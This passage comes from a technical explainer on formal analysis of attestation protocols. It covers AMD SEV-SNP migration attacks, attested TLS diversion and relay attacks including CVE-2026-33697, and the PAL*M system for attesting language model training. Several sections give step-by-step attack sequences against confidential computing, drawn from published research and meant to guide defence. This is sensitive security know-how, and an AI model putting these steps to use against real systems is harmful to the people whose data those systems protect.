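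The firmware version is the more important of the two, because old firmware may have a known vulnerability that exposes the server's guests. A provider can hide such a server even without mixing up any messages. It runs the guest on unpatched server A, moves it to patched server B shortly before the guest requests a report, and moves it back afterwards. Paradžik and colleagues call this a back-and-forth migration attack. The report is accurate when the firmware signs it, but the hospital's notes end up on A. The report also contains the firmware version from the guest's launch, but AMD specifies that importing a guest resets this value. Paradžik and colleagues' model allows two migrations per guest, the minimum this attack needs.

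### What would fix it

Giving the guest a new communication key after every migration would stop the message mix-ups, because the firmware on B couldn't decrypt a request made on A. Paradžik and colleagues hesitate to recommend this because it would require changing the guest's memory during the move, and they don't see how to do that without restarting the guest. A new key also wouldn't stop the back-and-forth attack, which uses only fresh requests.

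The researchers would rather have the migration agent refuse unsuitable destinations. When they added a check that both servers run the same firmware version, Tamarin proved that the back-and-forth attack was impossible. A practical agent would presumably also accept newer firmware and refuse only older versions. The researchers ask AMD to document the policy that agents must enforce and to explain how little the chip identifier and firmware version guarantee when migration is allowed. They also suggest that reports could describe the set of machines a guest may run on, since a single machine's identity is out of date as soon as the guest moves.

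A verifier already has some defences. AMD advises anyone who checks a guest's report to check the report from the guest's migration agent too, but this helps only if the verifier knows how the agent's code treats old firmware. A guest's policy can also set a minimum version of the firmware interface, which the destination server enforces. But AMD tracks security fixes with separate version numbers, so a server could meet the minimum and still lack a fix. The hospital's simplest defence is to accept only guests whose policy forbids migration, because the proofs about reports hold for those guests. The provider then has to shut a guest down to move it.

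### An attack that exists only in a model

Paradžik and colleagues have not run any of these attacks, and they don't claim that deployed systems are affected. They would have needed a malicious hypervisor and a guest driver that both support SEV-SNP migration, and no open-source hypervisor supported it. The KVM Forum slides *SNP Live Migration* (2024) describe a planned design for Linux in which a helper runs in a second virtual machine that shares the guest's memory. Linux did not yet support that sharing. In June 2026, Patra proposed a change to the Linux hypervisor (*KVM*, 2026) that would block even the migration of these guests within a single host, which Patra described as still "not fully implemented".

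An attack found in a model shows that the model's rules permit a certain sequence of events. The real system might have a check that the model omits, or lack a feature that the attack needs. Still, an attack is much easier to check than a proof, because a reader can compare its few steps with the specification one at a time, while an omission anywhere in the model can make a proof inapplicable. This attack depends on the firmware on B accepting a request made on A. AMD's list of what moves with a guest includes the communication keys and the message counters, so the design very probably has this weakness. It is much less clear whether any cloud provider runs agents that would let somebody exploit it.

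The evidence was stronger for the attack on SPDM, which worked on the reference software. It was stronger even for the relay against Samsung's Knox V2, which was untested but which Samsung accepted as possible in theory. Paradžik and colleagues disclosed their findings to AMD and report no reply. AMD's January 2025 specification still doesn't define a migration policy and leaves the transfer between agents out of scope. Nobody appears to have published a hardware test since.

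Several AI services rely on SEV-SNP, including sol pbc's journal application and Omega, the system for attesting AI agents. The migration attacks could affect such a service only if its guests' policies allow migration.

### The memory protection that the model takes for granted

In the Tamarin model, a guest's memory is a fact that only the rules for the guest and the firmware can consume, so the hypervisor can't tamper with it. On a real server, this protection has to come from the processor's encryption of the guest's memory and a table that records who owns each page.

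The hypervisor decides which physical page appears at each of the guest's addresses, so even when memory is encrypted, it could swap pages or restore old ones without decrypting anything. The Reverse Map Table therefore records each physical page's owner, the address where the owner should see it, and whether the owner has accepted it. Asad and colleagues trace what happens when a hypervisor tries to replace a page. It must first assign the new page to the guest, which causes the hardware to clear the acceptance mark. The next time the guest reads that address, the processor raises an exception. Since the guest had already accepted this address, the exception means that the page has been switched, and the guest should stop.

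Weerasena, Das (who works for AMD) and Mishra modelled these mechanisms in *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) using Rosette, a language that translates questions about a program into logic for an automatic solver. They checked 23 properties, for example that one guest's key can't decrypt another guest's memory and that nobody can reassign an accepted page to a different guest. The only property that failed was that a guest that is ready to run will eventually run. SEV-SNP doesn't promise this, since the hypervisor can always prevent a guest from running.

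The work verifies the design as AMD's public documents describe it, and does not examine the chip's circuits. Some of the checks are fairly shallow. In the published code for page ownership, the model assigns a page to guest 42 and the solver looks for a different guest that owns the same page, which a table with one owner per page rules out almost by definition. The model's migration commands come from the older SEV, in which the firmware handled the transfer, so the model doesn't cover migration agents. No one has proved that the memory protection in this model provides what the Tamarin model assumes.

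Neither model includes the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of an AMD processor. Researchers at ETH Zurich exploited it in an attack called Fabricked, which lets a malicious host read a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports, as Uko reported for Tom's Hardware. Unlike the migration attacks, Fabricked worked on real hardware, AMD's Zen 5 server processors. The researchers told AMD in August 2025. AMD acknowledged the flaw, published an advisory in April 2026, and issued firmware updates for three generations of processors.

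## Attested TLS: genuine evidence from the wrong machine

The hospital can learn what a server is running from a confidential virtual machine's report, but it still has to send its notes to that server over a network. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web connections, encrypts the traffic and confirms the server's name, but it does not identify the server's software. A quote does, but it usually does not identify the machine's owner or location. Attested TLS combines TLS with a quote, and many confidential computing services depend on it.

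In two prominent designs, the client checks what software the server runs but no longer checks the server's name, so an attacker can send the client to a different machine that passes every test.

### Before, during or after the handshake

A TLS connection starts with a handshake. Slightly simplified, the current version works like this:

1. The client sends a `ClientHello` with a nonce and a Diffie-Hellman value.
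2. The server answers with a `ServerHello` and its own value. Both sides compute a shared secret and derive handshake keys from it, which encrypt the remaining steps.
3. The server sends a `Certificate`, in which an authority vouches that a long-term public key belongs to the server of that name.
4. The server signs the transcript with the matching private key and sends the signature as `CertificateVerify`.
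5. Both sides send a `Finished` message with a check value over the transcript, and derive the application keys that will encrypt the actual data.

Intel's RA-TLS prepares the evidence before the handshake. The attested software generates a key pair, called the ephemeral key, and obtains a quote over a hash of the public half. It puts the quote in a self-signed certificate, which it sends in step 3. The client contributes no nonce, so the quote may be old.

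TLS-a, a design from an IETF draft, produces the evidence during the handshake. The client sends an attestation nonce in step 1, and the server responds in step 3 with a quote over the nonce and the hash of its ephemeral key.

The third option is to finish an ordinary handshake and then exchange a nonce and evidence inside the encrypted connection. This adds a round trip, but the client can repeat the exchange later without reconnecting.

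Both RA-TLS and TLS-a put the evidence in place of the ordinary certificate, and the server signs the transcript with its ephemeral key instead of its long-term key. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) describes this as replacing the goals of TLS with those of attestation.

### What the model covers

*Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols* (Sardar, 2025) analyses two attested TLS protocols with ProVerif, a tool that does much the same job as Tamarin. In its model, each physical machine has an identity, an attestation key, and a long-term key in a secure chip, and runs several virtual machines, each with its own ephemeral key. The client has a list of attestation public keys that it trusts.

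The attacker controls the network and may obtain any of these kinds of private key. The model can also weaken the cryptography, for instance by using a poor hash function. It assumes that the hardware measures software correctly, that the client has the right reference values, and that nobody changes the software after the measurement.

The goals concern attestation, TLS, and the combination of the two:

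| Goal | RA-TLS | TLS-a |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence arrives unaltered | holds | holds |
| The evidence is fresh | fails | holds |
| The attacker doesn't learn the attestation key, the ephemeral key or the client's encryption key | holds | holds |
| The client has reached the server it meant to reach | fails | fails |
| The evidence belongs to this connection | fails | fails |
| Client and server agree on all parameters | fails | fails |

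Most of these goals allow exceptions. For example, the client must reach the right server only if no attestation or ephemeral key has leaked and the cryptography is sound. Both protocols fail to meet even this weaker requirement.

### A diversion, step by step

Suppose the hospital wants to reach server A. Server B is another genuine machine that runs the same approved software, perhaps in another country. With TLS-a, the attack takes seven steps:

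1. The hospital's client sends a `ClientHello` with nonce *n*, addressed to A.
2. The attacker delivers the message to B.
3. B answers with its own Diffie-Hellman value, and the client and B derive handshake keys.
4. B's hardware signs *n*, the hash of B's ephemeral public key and the measurement. B sends this evidence as its certificate.
5. B signs the transcript with its ephemeral private key.
6. The client checks the evidence. It trusts the attestation key, the nonce is *n*, the measurement is the approved one, and the ephemeral key matches both the hash and the transcript signature.
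7. The handshake finishes, and the hospital sends its notes to B.

In ordinary TLS, the attack would fail because B would have to produce a certificate in A's name, but here the client never asks for one. This attack differs slightly from the relay against Samsung's Knox, in which a rooted phone presented another phone's report. Here B presents accurate evidence about itself, and the hospital is connected to B when it meant to reach A.

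The attacker must be able to control where the client's traffic goes, as a cloud provider can on its own network. The attacker also needs a second machine that runs the approved software and has an attestation key the client accepts, but doesn't need any of A's keys.

The attacker still can't read the notes, because B's TEE protects them, though the hospital has a legal problem if the notes had to stay in one country. The attacker can read them if it has broken B, for example by extracting its attestation key from the hardware, as the TEE.fail attack did. With that key, the attacker can sign the expected measurement together with an ephemeral key of its own, without running the approved software. Sardar and colleagues warn that one compromised TEE anywhere could break the security of all attested TLS connections. An attacker against ordinary TLS would have to steal A's own key or trick a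 certificate authority, so in this respect a client that switches to attested TLS can end up less secure.

The property that fails differs from one that holds by a single variable, as with the SEV-SNP reports. In Tamarin's notation, and again without the exceptions for leaked keys, the pair might look like this:

```
Holds:  Accepts(server, n, m) @i
          ==> Ex other #j. Signed(other, n, m) @j & j < i

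Fails:  Accepts(server, n, m) @i
          ==> Ex #j. Signed(server, n, m) @j & j < i
```

An analyst who wrote only the first formula would get a proof that some genuine machine produced the evidence.

Sardar lists five repairs for TLS-a. In one, the server sends an ordinary certificate for the machine's long-term key alongside the evidence and signs the transcript twice, once with that key and once with the ephemeral key. B then can't pass as A unless the attacker also has A's long-term key. In the model, all five repairs restore server authentication. Four of them still don't tie the evidence to the connection, which leaves them open to another attack.

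### Relay attacks and CVE-2026-33697

The next analysis started from a version of TLS-a in which the diversion was already fixed. *Early Attestation Considered Very Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) describes the results and the response to them. The researchers asked whether a client could accept evidence that a server had produced for somebody else's connection. They expressed this as a "correlation" property, which requires that a client and a server holding the same evidence also hold the same key.

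Many products put two things in the evidence, the client's attestation nonce and the hash of the server's ephemeral key. If an attacker has obtained server A's ephemeral private key, a relay goes roughly like this:

1. The client sends its `ClientHello` with nonce *n*, and the attacker's machine receives it.
2. The attacker's machine opens its own connection to A and sends *n* as the attestation nonce.
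3. A returns evidence that covers *n*, its ephemeral public key and the approved measurement.
4. The attacker's machine passes this evidence to the client, but uses its own Diffie-Hellman value.
5. It signs the transcript with A's ephemeral key.
6. The client finds everything correct, and the attacker holds the session keys.

If the client also demands an ordinary certificate, the attacker needs the private key for that too.

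The evidence fits both connections because the nonce and the public key are the same in both. Only the Diffie-Hellman secrets differ, and nothing in the evidence depends on them. The researchers tried seven ways of binding evidence to a connection, plus one of their own:

| What the evidence includes | Tied to the Diffie-Hellman secret | Tied to the handshake key | Tied to the application key |
|---|---|---|---|
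| The client's TLS nonce, its attestation nonce, the server's public key, or the last two together | no | no | no |
| An "early exporter", a value that TLS can derive early in the handshake, alone or with other values | yes | no | no |
| The researchers' proposal | yes | yes | no |

The corresponding repair in the 2025 slides adds a value computed from the handshake secret. In the relay above, A would compute this value from the secret it shares with the attacker. The client would expect a value computed from a different secret, so it would reject the evidence.

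No design in the table ties the evidence to the application key, because the evidence has to be sent before that key can be computed. The key depends on the transcript up to the server's `Finished` message, and that transcript includes the evidence, so evidence tied to the key would have to contain a value computed from itself. The remaining gap is narrower than the one that allowed the relay, because the two ends would already agree on the Diffie-Hellman secret and the handshake key.

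An attacker who breaks into a confidential virtual machine could read the notes there, but extracting its ephemeral key would also let them answer clients from any machine for as long as the key stays in use, even if they got it through a bug that has since been fixed. The attacker may not need to break in at all if the key is predictable. Sardar and colleagues point to a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return poorly random numbers while reporting success, though they don't claim that it exposed any particular attested TLS product. AMD's firmware signs whatever 64 bytes the guest supplies, so a report can't prove that only the guest knows the matching private key.

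### The products and their fixes

The researchers first notified a vendor in October 2025. Cocos AI, software for running AI workloads in TEEs, published an advisory in March 2026, and the flaw became CVE-2026-33697 with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. Its title in the catalogue, which Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, cite, refers to "relay attacks via extracted ephemeral TLS keys". By late November, the researchers described the affected systems as follows:

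| System | Status |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Attests after the handshake since version 0.9.0 |
| Privasys's versions of two TLS libraries | Archived; Privasys now attests after the handshake |
| Reference code of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group | Archived |
| The draft that defined TLS-a | Withdrawn by its authors |
| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | Still vulnerable, with an optional workaround |
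| Meta's Private Processing | Still vulnerable |

For Private Processing, the researchers cite Meta's technical white paper, which they read as following the withdrawn draft. Their timeline of vendors' acknowledgements doesn't include Meta. Their case therefore looks strong for the published design but weaker for the running service, which might have protections that the white paper omits.

The workaround in Contrast lets the client check which hardware produced the evidence. The researchers object that users have to trust Edgeless Systems to supply the right hardware identifiers. Also, on AMD machines, if the guest's policy allows migration, the chip identifier in a report doesn't reliably show where the guest was running.

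By November 26, the list had grown to 20 CVEs, 14 of them critical, and Sardar and colleagues use the scores to argue that attestation during the handshake is among the weakest links in confidential computing. These figures overstate the design's weakness, because many of the CVEs have little to do with it. The highest-rated CVE, at 9.6, concerns Contrast's policies failing to detect some substituted software images. Another came from a coding error in Cocos AI, which on AMD machines could accept evidence with an empty or missing binding value. Even an ideal binding would not have helped there, because the verifier didn't check it.

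The document is a personal draft that the IETF has not endorsed. It also claims that Germany's cybersecurity agency "has attested to" the flaw, but it quotes only a statement that confidential computing alone can't satisfy the requirements of digital sovereignty. The relay analysis has stronger support, since it passed peer review at ESORICS, a security conference, and several vendors changed their products in response.

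### Is attestation itself at fault?

In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) replies that the research exposed a bad way of binding attestation to a connection but did not break the hardware's root of trust. Van Lare is a vice president at Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software and says its own architecture already avoids the problem.

The models support much of this. Evidence arrives unaltered in both RA-TLS and TLS-a, and the relay succeeds without a forged quote. But the models can't show that the hardware measures correctly, because they assume it does. Van Lare's description of the problem as "one specific way" of binding is also too narrow, because all seven existing candidates failed.

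The diversion is harder to attribute to TLS alone. If a quote doesn't identify the machine, the client can't use it to detect that it has reached the wrong one, whatever message carries the quote. The client has to get the machine's identity from somewhere else, such as an ordinary certificate or a trustworthy list of hardware identifiers. Van Lare recommends attesting a machine first and provisioning it afterwards. If only attested machines receive the private key for a certificate, clients can go back to checking the name. They then have to trust whoever hands out the keys, and neither analysis covers that arrangement.

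### The SEAT working group

TLS-a was first submitted to the IETF's TLS working group for adoption. That group has a Formal Analysis Triage Team, which considers whether a proposed change to TLS needs formal analysis. *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025) reports a ProVerif analysis showing that the eighth version of TLS-a broke server authentication. Work on TLS-a later moved to a new working group, SEAT.

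To Sardar's knowledge, SEAT is the first IETF working group whose charter mentions formal analysis. The charter also requires designs to bind the evidence to the connection and forbids changes to TLS itself. The ban on changes excludes some of the repairs for TLS-a, such as a new handshake message for the evidence.

SEAT's participants disagree about when to attest. One draft places attestation during the handshake, with an optional second round afterwards, while a competing draft places it only afterwards. Sardar and colleagues favour the second approach. They argue that the first adds complexity but no extra security property, and that evidence sent during the handshake reveals details of the server's hardware and firmware to a client the server hasn't yet authenticated. They are parties to the dispute, though, and Sardar was one of SEAT's proponents. ProVerif models that anyone can run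 show the failures of the other designs, but Sardar and colleagues say only that they "believe" attestation after the handshake can tie evidence to the application key.

DMTF had already published the SPDM standard when analysis found the attack on it. The analysis of TLS-a came early enough for the draft to be withdrawn before it became a standard, but products had already copied it. The early analysis therefore did less to protect users than to protect the standard.

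### ProVerif and Tamarin

Tamarin and ProVerif both use the symbolic model of cryptography, assume an attacker who controls the network, and can prove properties for an unlimited number of sessions. ProVerif's events correspond to Tamarin's action facts, and its queries, such as "whenever the client finishes with these parameters, a server ran with the same ones", correspond to Tamarin's lemmas.

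Tamarin and ProVerif differ in how the analyst describes a protocol. ProVerif uses sequences of steps, which could have hidden the attack on SPDM that Tamarin's separate rules exposed. A TLS handshake has a fairly fixed order, so the sequence style suits it better.

ProVerif and Tamarin also search differently. ProVerif translates the protocol into logical clauses, such as "if the attacker knows *x*, the attacker can learn *y*", and works out what follows from them. It can apply a clause any number of times, even if the real step happens only once. This simplification only ever adds to the attacker's power, so a property that ProVerif proves does hold in the model. But ProVerif may also find an apparent attack that no actual run can produce, in which case it reports that it can't decide. Tamarin keeps track of facts that a rule has consumed, so it is more precise about changing state, such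 as the message counters in SEV-SNP. However, its search more often needs help from the analyst.

ProVerif and Tamarin also differ in how they model Diffie-Hellman. ProVerif models of TLS rely on an equation under which both sides get the same secret regardless of the order in which they combine their numbers. Tamarin's built-in theory also covers multiplying and inverting the secret numbers. *Potential Risks of Standalone ML-KEM in TLS 1.3* (Sardar, 2026) points out that the ProVerif equation doesn't apply to ML-KEM, a newer key exchange designed to resist quantum computers, so the existing ProVerif proofs don't carry over to it.

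The diversion is possible because the client omits a check, so Tamarin would probably find it as readily as ProVerif, provided the analyst writes a property that names the intended server.

### PRA-TLS: the same question in Tamarin

*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) extends RA-TLS to cover a different gap. Standard attestation covers an Intel SGX enclave but not the ordinary application around it, which decides what goes into the enclave and what happens to the results. A malicious application can therefore use a genuine enclave.

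PRA-TLS therefore adds a trusted background program, the Attester Daemon, which measures the application. In this protocol the attested machine is the TLS client and the verifier is the server:

1. The verifier sends a nonce during the handshake.
2. The enclave passes the nonce to the daemon. The message has to go through the untrusted application.
3. The daemon hashes the application's code. It has the machine's TPM sign this hash, the nonce and the measurements from startup.
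4. The daemon also uses an enclave of its own to encrypt the nonce with a "sealing key". Only enclaves on the same machine that come from the same signer can derive this key.
5. The application's enclave derives the sealing key as well and checks the encrypted nonce. If it is correct, the enclave puts the TPM's evidence in its certificate and sends it to the verifier.

The encrypted nonce should prevent a malicious application from using evidence from a healthy machine, because that machine has a different sealing key. A connection with this protection took a median of 1.3 seconds, compared with 2.8 milliseconds for plain TLS with a certificate prepared in advance.

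Tamarin verified all the lemmas, including an executability check. The lemmas cover replayed evidence, altered or forged evidence, relays, the secrecy of the sealing key and the order of the steps. The trusted parts are extensive, since the firmware, the Linux kernel and the daemon must all remain uncompromised.

The lemmas would not detect a diversion, for two reasons. The model replaces the TLS handshake with a secure channel, so an attacker in the model has no handshake to redirect to another machine. The model also leaves out the attestation of the application's enclave. Sasaki and colleagues justify this omission by citing earlier formal studies, including one they describe as verifying RA-TLS, although its title includes "Vulnerabilities in Intel's RA-TLS Protocol".

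Adding the handshake to the model wouldn't be enough, because the lemmas don't name a machine. Much simplified, two of them are:

```
Verified(quote, startup, code, n, ak)
  ==> CreateEvidences(quote, startup, code, n) happened earlier

Verified(quote, startup, code, n, ak)
  ==> DaemonSealkey(n, k) and EnclaveSealkey(n, k) happened earlier
      for some sealing key k
```

If the verifier's whole connection ended at machine B, B's daemon would create the evidence and B's two enclaves would derive the same key, so both lemmas would hold. The TPM's attestation key `ak` could identify the machine, but it appears only on the left-hand side of the formulas.

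The lemmas may even miss the relay they are meant to exclude. The first concerns the machine that made the evidence and the second the machine whose sealing keys match, but only the nonce connects them. As the paper describes the messages, a malicious application on machine A could try this:

1. It gives the nonce to A's own daemon. The evidence that comes back would expose the application, but the nonce is correctly encrypted with A's sealing key.
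2. It relays the same nonce to healthy machine B and receives good evidence, with the nonce encrypted under B's key.
3. It hands A's enclave the evidence from B and the encrypted nonce from A.

The encrypted nonce would pass the enclave's check, and the enclave would forward B's evidence. The verifier would accept that evidence if it trusts both machines' TPMs. Both lemmas hold in this run, since B's daemon did create the evidence and A's enclaves did derive the same key. The attack is untested, and the model or the prototype may contain a check that the paper doesn't describe. A likely fix is for the daemon's enclave to encrypt a hash of the evidence along with the nonce. Testing that fix would require adding a variable for the machine to the lemmas, shared by the fact that records the evidence and the facts that record the sealing keys.

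## PAL*M: attesting how a language model was trained and run

The protocols discussed so far produce evidence about what a machine is running. A regulator who asks which data went into a model, or how the model scored on a safety test, needs evidence of something a machine did, possibly months earlier. PAL\*M produces such evidence for language models, and its designers checked the protocol with Tamarin. The protocol is probably sound, but the published Tamarin model gives little support for that conclusion, because the verifier in the model can only receive genuine quotes.

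### Property attestation and Laminator

In ordinary attestation, the verifier checks for one particular measurement. Property attestation instead checks whether the measured object has a given property, and the verifier accepts any measurement that a trusted authority has listed for that property.

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to machine learning. Companies publish "model cards" that describe a model's training data and test scores, but readers have to trust the company. Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, can compute some scores itself and sign the result, but the company has to give it the model first. Laminator runs the computation inside an Intel SGX enclave on the company's own machine. To attest a model's accuracy, the enclave hashes the model and the test set, runs the test, and obtains a quote over the two hashes and the score. A verifier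 who trusts the enclave's code can then trust the score without seeing the model or the test set.

Laminator's verifier keeps a list of enclave measurements and the claims it accepts from each, so it rejects a claim about training data from an enclave that measures accuracy. No enclave can establish certain facts, such as where a dataset came from, so a certifier has to examine the dataset and sign its hash. The hashes also link quotes. If one quote attests that model *x* was trained on dataset *y*, and another that *x* gave a certain answer, the verifier can conclude that the answer came from a model trained on *y*.

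The largest model in Laminator's tests had 14.7 million parameters, and everything ran inside one enclave on an ordinary processor. Zero-knowledge proofs, which rely on mathematics instead of trusted hardware, are even slower. Verifying one training iteration of the image model VGG11 with such a proof takes about 15 minutes, and Laminator trained that model for ten full passes over its data.

### What PAL\*M attests

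Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extended property attestation to language models. Their system runs in a confidential virtual machine on Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100. It attests these operations:

| Operation | The quote covers hashes of |
|---|---|
| Preprocessing a dataset | The dataset before and after |
| Computing statistics about a dataset | The dataset and the statistics |
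| Training | The dataset, the model's architecture, the tokenizer (which splits text into units), the training settings and the trained model |
| Fine-tuning, or quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits) | The original model, the tokenizer, the settings, any dataset and the resulting model |
| Evaluation | The model, the tokenizer, the test set and the score |
| A single answer | The prompt, the model, the tokenizer and the answer |
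| An answer in a chat session | The same, plus the history of the session |

If the operation uses the GPU, the evidence also includes a signed token from the GPU about its own firmware and settings.

### From request to quote

Suppose a regulator wants proof that a supplier fine-tuned the hospital's summarising model on an approved set of patient records. The process goes like this:

1. The hypervisor starts a virtual machine with PAL\*M's software. Intel's TDX module, which manages confidential virtual machines, measures it.
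2. An "initiator", here the supplier, sends a request. It names the operation and contains a challenge and the inputs, or directions to them. The hypervisor saves all this to disk.
3. The virtual machine reads the base model, the settings and the dataset into its protected memory and hashes them there.
4. It fine-tunes the model on the GPU, obtains the GPU's token and hashes the finished model.
5. It gives the TDX module the operation, the challenge and the hashes. The processor adds the virtual machine's measurement and computes a message authentication code (MAC), a check value made with a key that no software can read.
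6. The hypervisor carries this report to the quoting enclave, an SGX enclave that checks the MAC and signs the contents. The result is the quote.
7. The initiator passes the quote to the regulator. The regulator checks the signature and the challenge, and compares the measurements of the virtual machine, the TDX module and the GPU with reference values from Intel and NVIDIA. It then compares the dataset's hash with the one that a trusted authority has published for the approved records.

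PAL\*M treats the hypervisor as untrusted, although the hypervisor handles the inputs in step 2 and the report in step 6. If it alters an input on disk, the hash in step 3 changes. If it alters the report, the MAC no longer matches. The regulator sees only hashes, so the model and the patient records stay confidential.

A regulator who reads the quote a year later can't have sent a nonce for it, so Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest deriving the challenge from a timestamp. Timestamps are predictable, so a supplier could run an operation early under a later date, as in the preplay attack on a counter. This hardly matters for training, because the date doesn't change which dataset produced the model. For single answers, the bigger danger is that a provider asks the same question many times and attests only the answer it likes. The researchers suggest that verifiers publish nonces with an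 expiry time, or require attestations to cover whole chat sessions. An expiring nonce limits how long the provider can keep trying, but the protocol doesn't stop it from using one nonce for several attempts.

### Hashing records in any order

Step 3 is simple when the dataset fits in memory, because the virtual machine can load and hash it once. Datasets for language models can exceed 800 gigabytes, so the software usually leaves them on disk and reads each record as needed. The hypervisor controls the disk and could supply one version of a record for hashing and another for training.

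PAL\*M prevents this by hashing each record at the moment of use. But training software draws records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would come out differently for every order, so it would never match a reference value. PAL\*M uses a multiset hash instead. A multiset is a collection in which repetitions count but order doesn't. The hash of a multiset *M* is a product:

```
MSH(M) = product, over every possible record b, of h(b)^M_b    (mod q)
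```

Here `h` turns a record into a number, `M_b` is the number of times *b* occurs in *M*, and *q* is a large prime.

For example, a dataset might contain three records, "cat", "dog" and "owl", and the modulus might be a tiny prime, 101. PAL\*M hashes each record together with its index, which is its position in the dataset. If the results are 7 for (cat, 1), 12 for (dog, 2) and 5 for (owl, 3), the product is 7 × 12 × 5 = 420, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 101. If training starts with the owl, the product is 5 × 7 × 12, and the remainder is still 16.

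Now suppose the hypervisor returns "dog" when the virtual machine asks for record 1, and "cat" when it asks for record 2. If PAL\*M hashed the records alone, the product would stay the same and the swap would go undetected. With the index, the virtual machine hashes (dog, 1) and (cat, 2), which give other numbers, say 30 and 9. The product is now 30 × 9 × 5 = 1,350, with remainder 37, so the hash no longer matches. Detecting the swap matters because the order in which a model sees its data can affect the result, including how fairly it treats different groups.

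With a prime as small as 101, an attacker could easily find other records with the same product. The prototype uses a 2048-bit prime, which should make this infeasible.

The method works only if the operation reads every record exactly once. For operations on part of a dataset, PAL*M suggests a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that lets the virtual machine check each record separately. In a further operation, "measurement binding", the virtual machine reads the dataset and attests that its ordinary hash and multiset hash belong to the same data. This helps when the trusted authority has published only an ordinary hash.

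### What it costs

Chantasantitam and colleagues report most overheads as a share of the total running time, which makes the large ones look smaller. The table compares the running times directly, and both columns are for a machine that already uses TDX.

| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, dataset in memory | 401.60 min | 401.65 min | 0.01% |
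| Training GPT-2, dataset on disk | 401.20 min | 425.03 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, dataset on disk | 258.07 min | 261.74 min | 1% |
| Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B | 773.84 s | 812.92 s | 5% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on general knowledge (MMLU), test set on disk | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 13% |
| A chat of 50 questions with Llama-3.1-8B | 227.02 s | 256.19 s | 13% |
| Computing statistics about a collection of books, on disk | 331.73 min | 576.97 min | 74% |
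| One answer from Llama-3.1-8B | 14.54 s | 43.31 s | 198% |

The multiset hash takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record for every operation. That is small compared with the 43 milliseconds it takes to train GPT-2 on a record, but large compared with the 4 milliseconds for computing statistics. A version based on elliptic curves cut the hashing overhead by 47% in one test, but its timing depends on the data, which could reveal information about a private dataset.

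Attesting a single answer is slow for a different reason. PAL\*M spends 27 of the 43 seconds on hashing, and that time grows with the size of the model, so nearly all of it must go to the weights. In *Towards Verifiable ML Properties using Trusted Hardware*, Duddu suggests that the virtual machine could create a signing key, attest it once and sign every answer with it, which brings the overhead down to between 0.17% and 1.17%. The verifier would then presumably have to trust that the weights haven't changed since the machine attested the key.

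The researchers trained only one model from scratch, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. PAL\*M assumes that a model's weights fit into the memory of one GPU, and the researchers leave training across many machines to future work. Developers train the largest models on many thousands of GPUs, so PAL\*M can't yet attest the training runs that regulators worry about most.

### The Tamarin model

The third version of the paper has a Tamarin model in an appendix. The researchers plan to release their code after peer review but don't appear to have published any model files yet, so outsiders can check only the printed rules and lemmas.

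The model has six goals:

- the keys stay secret;
- the virtual machine's image in an accepted quote is one that somebody installed;
- the quoting enclave signed the quote;
- the enclave checked the MAC first;
- the output came from the stated operation and inputs;
- the inputs were loaded into protected memory.

The researchers checked these goals in four cases. The dataset is either in memory or on disk, and the output is either public or private. Much simplified, the rules for a dataset in memory and a public output are:

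```
Start:    [ In(image) ]
            -->  [ !Running(image), !Key(k), !SignKey(qsk) ]
Inputs:   [ In(op), In(I), In(chal), !Running(image) ]
            -->  [ Inputs(op, I, chal, image) ]
Execute:  [ Inputs(op, I, chal, image) ]
            -->  [ Complete(op, I, chal, runOp(op, I), image) ]
Report:   [ Complete(op, I, chal, O, image), !Key(k) ]
            -->  [ Out(hashes, mac), ReportReady(op, I, chal, O, image, k) ]
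Quote:    [ ReportReady(op, I, chal, O, image, k), In(hashes, mac), !SignKey(qsk) ]
            -->  [ Out(O, sig), SignatureReady(op, I, chal, O, image, sig) ]
Verify:   [ SignatureReady(op, I, chal, O, image, sig), In(O, sig) ]
            -->  [ ]      leaves the label VrfAccepts(...)
```

`I` stands for all the inputs and `O` for the output. The function `runOp` represents the operation, and the paper gives no equations for it. The term `runOp(op, I)` could stand for fine-tuning, a test or anything else, so no proof about it can show that PAL\*M's software trains a model correctly.

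In the Tamarin model, the attacker supplies the virtual machine's image, but the machine hashes its inputs correctly and runs the requested operation whichever image the attacker loads. A real attacker could load software that misreports the dataset, and the regulator would have to notice that the software's measurement differs from the reference value. The model includes neither such software nor the regulator's comparison.

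The Tamarin model has no term for the GPU. Chantasantitam and colleagues treat the GPU and the virtual machine as a single trusted unit because, they say, the two set up their SPDM session before the virtual machine launches. That order is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's design, in which a driver inside the virtual machine sets up the session. The researchers also write that their lemma about the virtual machine's image extends to the GPU, but that follows only from the single-unit assumption, because the model cannot represent a wrong GPU.

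The model also reduces Intel's part of the process to two ideal keys, one for the MAC and one for the signature. Sardar (2024) modelled TDX attestation in much more detail and presented a formal proof that the trusted computing base Intel claimed for it was insecure, a kind of result that a model with two ideal keys can't reproduce.

### A verifier that sees only genuine quotes

The rule `Verify` needs a signature from the network, which the attacker controls. It also needs a `SignatureReady` fact containing the same signature. Only the rule `Quote` produces these facts, and they never travel over the network. In effect, the verifier has a private channel from the quoting enclave, through which it receives the expected signature, the operation, the inputs, the challenge and the output.

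If the attacker forges a quote, no `SignatureReady` fact contains the forged signature, so `Verify` can't fire and the trace never records an acceptance. Forgeries therefore can't violate any lemma about accepted quotes, and showing this takes no cryptographic reasoning.

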